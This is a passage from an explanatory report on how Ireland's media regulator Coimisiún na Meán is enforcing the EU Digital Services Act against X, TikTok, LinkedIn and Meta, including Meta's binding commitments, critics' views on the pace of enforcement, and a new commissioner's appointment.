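| LinkedIn | No suspension reported | No challenge reported |
| Facebook and Instagram | Unclear | No ruling reported on Meta Platforms' case |

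The court suspended the X investigation less than four weeks after it opened. The March ruling against X did not restart it, because that ruling concerned only the complaint referrals. Although the X investigation was the first of the five to open, it had been active for only a few weeks by the end of November 2026, while the TikTok and LinkedIn investigations had been open for almost a year.

It is also unclear whether Musk or his companies have appealed against any of the DSA rulings. In January 2026 the High Court allowed X to appeal against its earlier defeat over the Online Safety Code, according to Waterford News' *X permitted to appeal High Court’s dismissal*. An appeal over the meaning of "provider" would also matter to ByteDance and Meta Platforms, since a higher court could overturn the reasoning that now counts against them.

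## What has enforcement achieved, and how willing to enforce do observers think it is?

None of the regulator's five DSA investigations appears to have produced a finding, a fine or a commitment agreement by 7 December 2026. Users' gains so far have come from outside these investigations. Some providers changed their reporting tools during the supervisory review that began in September 2024, and Meta has promised to change its tools as part of a case the Commission led with the regulator's help.

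### What Meta has promised

The European Commission opened its case against Meta on 30 April 2024. Part of it concerned how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and how they appeal against moderation decisions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Coimisiún na Meán cooperated on this part and referred dozens of user complaints to the Commission.

In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings, which Meta could contest before any final decision. It found that Meta's reporting process had unnecessary steps, made extra demands on users and used dark patterns that could confuse them or put them off. Meta's appeal systems did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Meta denied breaching the DSA and said it had already changed its tools.

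On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, so the changes are due by about the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) described the main ones:

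- Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, instead of the current 11 to 20.
- The form will already contain some details for logged-in users, such as their name and the address of the post.
- Users can pick a common category, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of writing a legal explanation.
- Meta will clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks its own rules.
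- It will remove "emotionally manipulative" wording, including messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting.
- Users who appeal against the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

The Commission then closed these two parts of the case, apparently without a fine. If Meta does what it has promised, this will be the largest practical change so far that the regulator has contributed to. It's hard to say how much credit the regulator deserves, because the Commission ran the case and would have had evidence besides the Irish complaints.

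The commitments could also help the regulator with TikTok and LinkedIn, where it suspects a similar confusion between reporting a crime and flagging a breach of the platform's rules. They make it harder to argue that a large platform cannot separate the two kinds of report, though they don't prove that either company broke the law. They are less useful for the X investigation, because the appeal changes that The Brussels Times described are for people whose posts Meta has removed or demoted, while the regulator's main concern about X is people whose reports X has rejected.

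The rest of the Commission's case against Meta continues. On 3 December 2026 it issued another preliminary finding, that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists a lack of adequate tools for reporting those advertisements among the failings.

### The Commission's other cases

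In May 2026 Carolan said the regulator was "assisting" in four Commission investigations, two into TikTok and one each into X and Shein. That could mean searching premises, demanding documents or passing on complaints (as it did with Meta), but the regulator does not appear to have said publicly which it did. Carolan's list omits Meta, although the regulator had worked on that case too, so the figure of four may understate its involvement.

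The Commission has gone furthest against X. Its December 2025 decision, which fined X €120 million, was the first enforcement action under the DSA. According to Carolan, it came about 24 months after the Commission began assessing X's compliance. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, which X still has to carry out (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

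The Commission also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in the first half of 2026. It found that Temu had assessed its risks using general information about e-commerce instead of studying its own service, according to a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Coimisiún na Meán has no power to enforce the duty to assess these risks.

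| Case | Opened | Result by 7 December 2026 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission: X | About December 2023 | Fine in December 2025, action plan in July 2026 | About 24 months to the fine |
| Commission: Meta's reporting and appeal tools | 30 April 2024 | Binding commitments | 31 months |
| Regulator: X | 12 November 2025 | None announced | Almost 13 months, about 11 of them under a stay |
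| Regulator: TikTok and LinkedIn | 2 December 2025 | None announced | 12 months |
| Regulator: Facebook and Instagram | 5 May 2026 | None announced | 7 months |

Coimisiún na Meán's open investigations are not yet late compared with the European Commission's. The Commission took about 18 months to reach even preliminary findings on Meta's reporting tools, and Coimisiún na Meán has been investigating TikTok and LinkedIn for a year.

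### The case that the regulator is slow

The most detailed criticism comes from the four organisations that complained about Meta's feeds in April 2025 and waited 13 months for the regulator to open an investigation. In their joint statement, published by EDRi, they welcomed the decision but said "Meta's abuses have already gone on for too long". They also called the regulator's communication with them "limited and rather restricted" and said they would have liked more direct engagement.

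During those 13 months, Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands, won, and won again on appeal. A court has an easier job in some respects, since the two sides bring it their evidence and its order covers one country. The regulator says it worked closely with the Commission and other national coordinators before it acted, which must have taken time. But to open an investigation it needed only a "reason to suspect" an infringement, a much lower threshold than a court must meet to find one. A Dutch court had already found an infringement in 2025, so it is difficult to see why the regulator needed until May 2026.

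Others have made milder versions of the same complaint. Noeline Blackwell of the Children's Rights Alliance, an Irish charity, said the regulator "isn't the fastest operator in the world" but "can be the most comprehensive" (Clarke, *Children's Rights Alliance calls on Meta to engage with media watchdog investigation*). Carolan wrote that Brussels was pressing Ireland to improve its "lackluster performance as Europe's de facto tech regulator", which criticises the country more than this one body. In a September 2026 editorial, The Irish Times (2026) called social media regulation in general "always one step behind" and noted the companies' hostility to official oversight.

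The dates suggest the regulator has been slow mainly in deciding to investigate. It opened the TikTok and LinkedIn investigations almost 15 months after sending its September 2024 letters. Its first formal DSA investigation came 21 months after it gained its powers in February 2024. The Commission's duties towards very large platforms began in August 2023, and on Carolan's timeline it was already assessing X about four months later.

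There are some reasonable excuses:

Coimisiún na Meán was less than a year old when it took on the DSA. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2026), it spent part of 2024 building a system for deciding which risks to pursue and how to check compliance. Staff numbers alone would not show how stretched it was, because it also regulates radio stations and funds films. These circumstances are a much better excuse for 2024 than for the wait over Meta in 2025 and 2026.

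Germany's coordinator received more than 2,000 DSA complaints in 2025 (MLex, *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025*, 2026). Most concerned very large platforms with legal representatives in Ireland, and the coordinator referred those to Coimisiún na Meán. Germany alone may therefore have sent the Irish regulator more than a thousand complaints in a year. That is a lot to process, but the complaints also gave the regulator plenty of early evidence about which systems were failing.

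The regulator told Carolan in May 2026 that it was facing 12 legal actions by technology companies. X filed five more in July, and Meta Platforms also went to court. These cases take up lawyers' and senior staff's time even when no judge grants a stay. The stay explains nearly all of the delay in the X investigation since it opened, but not the 21 months before it opened.

Germany's coordinator also opened 26 investigations of its own, while the Irish regulator opened five. The comparison is not very informative, because most of the largest platforms fall outside German jurisdiction and an investigation into a small service may need far less work than one into TikTok.

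### The case that it is willing

Carolan saw the Meta investigations as a move "deeper" into DSA oversight, and noted that the regulator had opened all five of its cases within six months. The organisations behind the Meta complaint called the investigation "an important step forward". Though impatient, they seemed to hope the regulator would use its powers, and described it as arguably the most important DSA enforcer besides the Commission.

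When Coimisiún na Meán opened the Meta cases, Digital Services Commissioner John Evans said that where it found evidence of non-compliance "we won't hesitate to act", according to the regulator. Regulators often make such promises, and the complainants had by then waited 13 months.

Coimisiún na Meán's conduct in the X case is better evidence of its willingness to enforce. It chose to investigate Musk and X Holdings as well as X's Irish company, and defended that choice through a year of litigation. A regulator trying to avoid conflict would probably have investigated only the Irish company. It also opened the two Meta investigations while the X case was suspended, and in September 2026 it started its first investigation under the Online Safety Code, again into X.

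The criticism that Coimisiún na Meán is unwilling to enforce fits the period before November 2025 better than the period since. The regulator has shown that it will open cases against powerful companies and defend those cases. It has not yet had to decide whether to impose a large fine, which would be a harder test of its willingness to enforce.

### Political and economic pressure

Carolan saw signs that politicians might be pressing regulators to go easier on companies, most of them American, for fear of worsening tensions between Europe and the US. Her main example was a competition case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in April 2026 that the Commission had finished its investigation but postponed the fine after its president, Ursula von der Leyen, intervened. More than 30 civil society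 groups said the delay "compromises the goals and the efficient enforcement" of EU digital rules.

That example suggests that pressure is most likely to matter once an investigation is complete and only the fine remains, because that is when the Commission reportedly held back. Coimisiún na Meán has not reached that stage in any of its DSA cases. The example also concerns a different law and authority, so it does not show that anyone has pressured Coimisiún na Meán.

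Ireland has an additional reason for caution. Technology companies with European headquarters there bring jobs and tax revenue, so a dispute with them could harm Ireland more than most other member states. Campaigners have long accused another Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, of being too soft on US technology companies based there, according to The Irish Times' *Privacy groups assail appointment of ex-tech lobbyist to Irish tech regulator* (2025). The data regulator fined Meta €251 million in December 2024, according to the same report. Some of this suspicion now extends to Coimisiún na Meán, but it is a separate body with a much shorter record, and criticism of the data regulator is weak evidence of how Coimisiún na Meán will behave.

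Some of the pressure, including demands from Brussels, favours enforcement. Carolan cited a May 2026 poll in which 71% of the Irish public wanted the EU to seek greater independence from the US. In an earlier poll by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), 75% wanted more regulation of technology platforms. Carolan also thought that a two-to-three-year investigation of Meta might work in Europe's favour, depending on how relations with the US develop. On that timetable, users who want to change their feed now would wait until between May 2028 and May 2029 for a decision.

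### Does it go too far?

The main critics on this side are the companies that have taken the regulator to court. X, for example, accused it of acting beyond its powers. The High Court's rulings so far weaken that accusation, though they do not settle whether the regulator is using its powers wisely.

Meta has a different objection. It told Clarke that it disagreed with "any suggestion that we have breached the DSA", had made substantial changes to comply, and had announced a feed option without profiling in 2023. The regulator is asking whether people can easily find that option and keep using it, so its existence is only a partial answer.

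A broader worry about laws like the DSA is that they push platforms to remove lawful speech. In its five investigations, the regulator isn't asking any platform to take down a particular post, and the Meta cases are about giving users more choice over what they see, so the investigations are not an obvious example. The worry applies more to the other three cases, because easier reporting and a right to appeal when a platform leaves a post up would probably lead to more removals, some of them mistaken, although the people who posted them could appeal.

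### A former Twitter executive joins

On 17 November 2026 the government announced that Sinéad McSweeney would become Online Safety Commissioner. She replaces Niamh Hodnett, whose move to the communications regulator ComReg was announced in May (Law Society of Ireland, *Online-safety chief to take up ComReg role*, 2026). McSweeney spent a decade at Twitter, now X, and most of Coimisiún na Meán's court cases have involved that company.

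Officials welcomed Sinéad McSweeney's appointment as Online Safety Commissioner. Peter Burke, the minister responsible, said online safety needed regulators with "the commitment and experience" to make the rules effective, according to Irish Legal News' *Sinéad McSweeney appointed Ireland’s Online Safety Commissioner*. Coimisiún na Meán said her time at Twitter had given her a deep understanding of how platforms work. Her appointment does not seem to have drawn a public protest like the one in October 2025, when privacy groups attacked the appointment of a former Meta lobbyist to the Data Protection Commission.

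McSweeney's history with Twitter may be part of the reason. According to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026), she settled a High Court action against the company in 2022. Treating her as the industry's friend is therefore too simple, and X could just as easily complain that she is biased against it.

McSweeney's appointment should have little effect on the day-to-day running of the DSA investigations. Evans remains the commissioner responsible for them, while she will oversee policy, research and strategy. She could matter more at the end of a case, when a panel of at least three commissioners decides whether a provider broke the law. The regulator had five commissioners in 2024. If it still has five, and Evans has to stay off the X panel because he ordered the investigation, four are left. If McSweeney also stepped aside because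 of her past at Twitter, that would leave three, the minimum for a panel.
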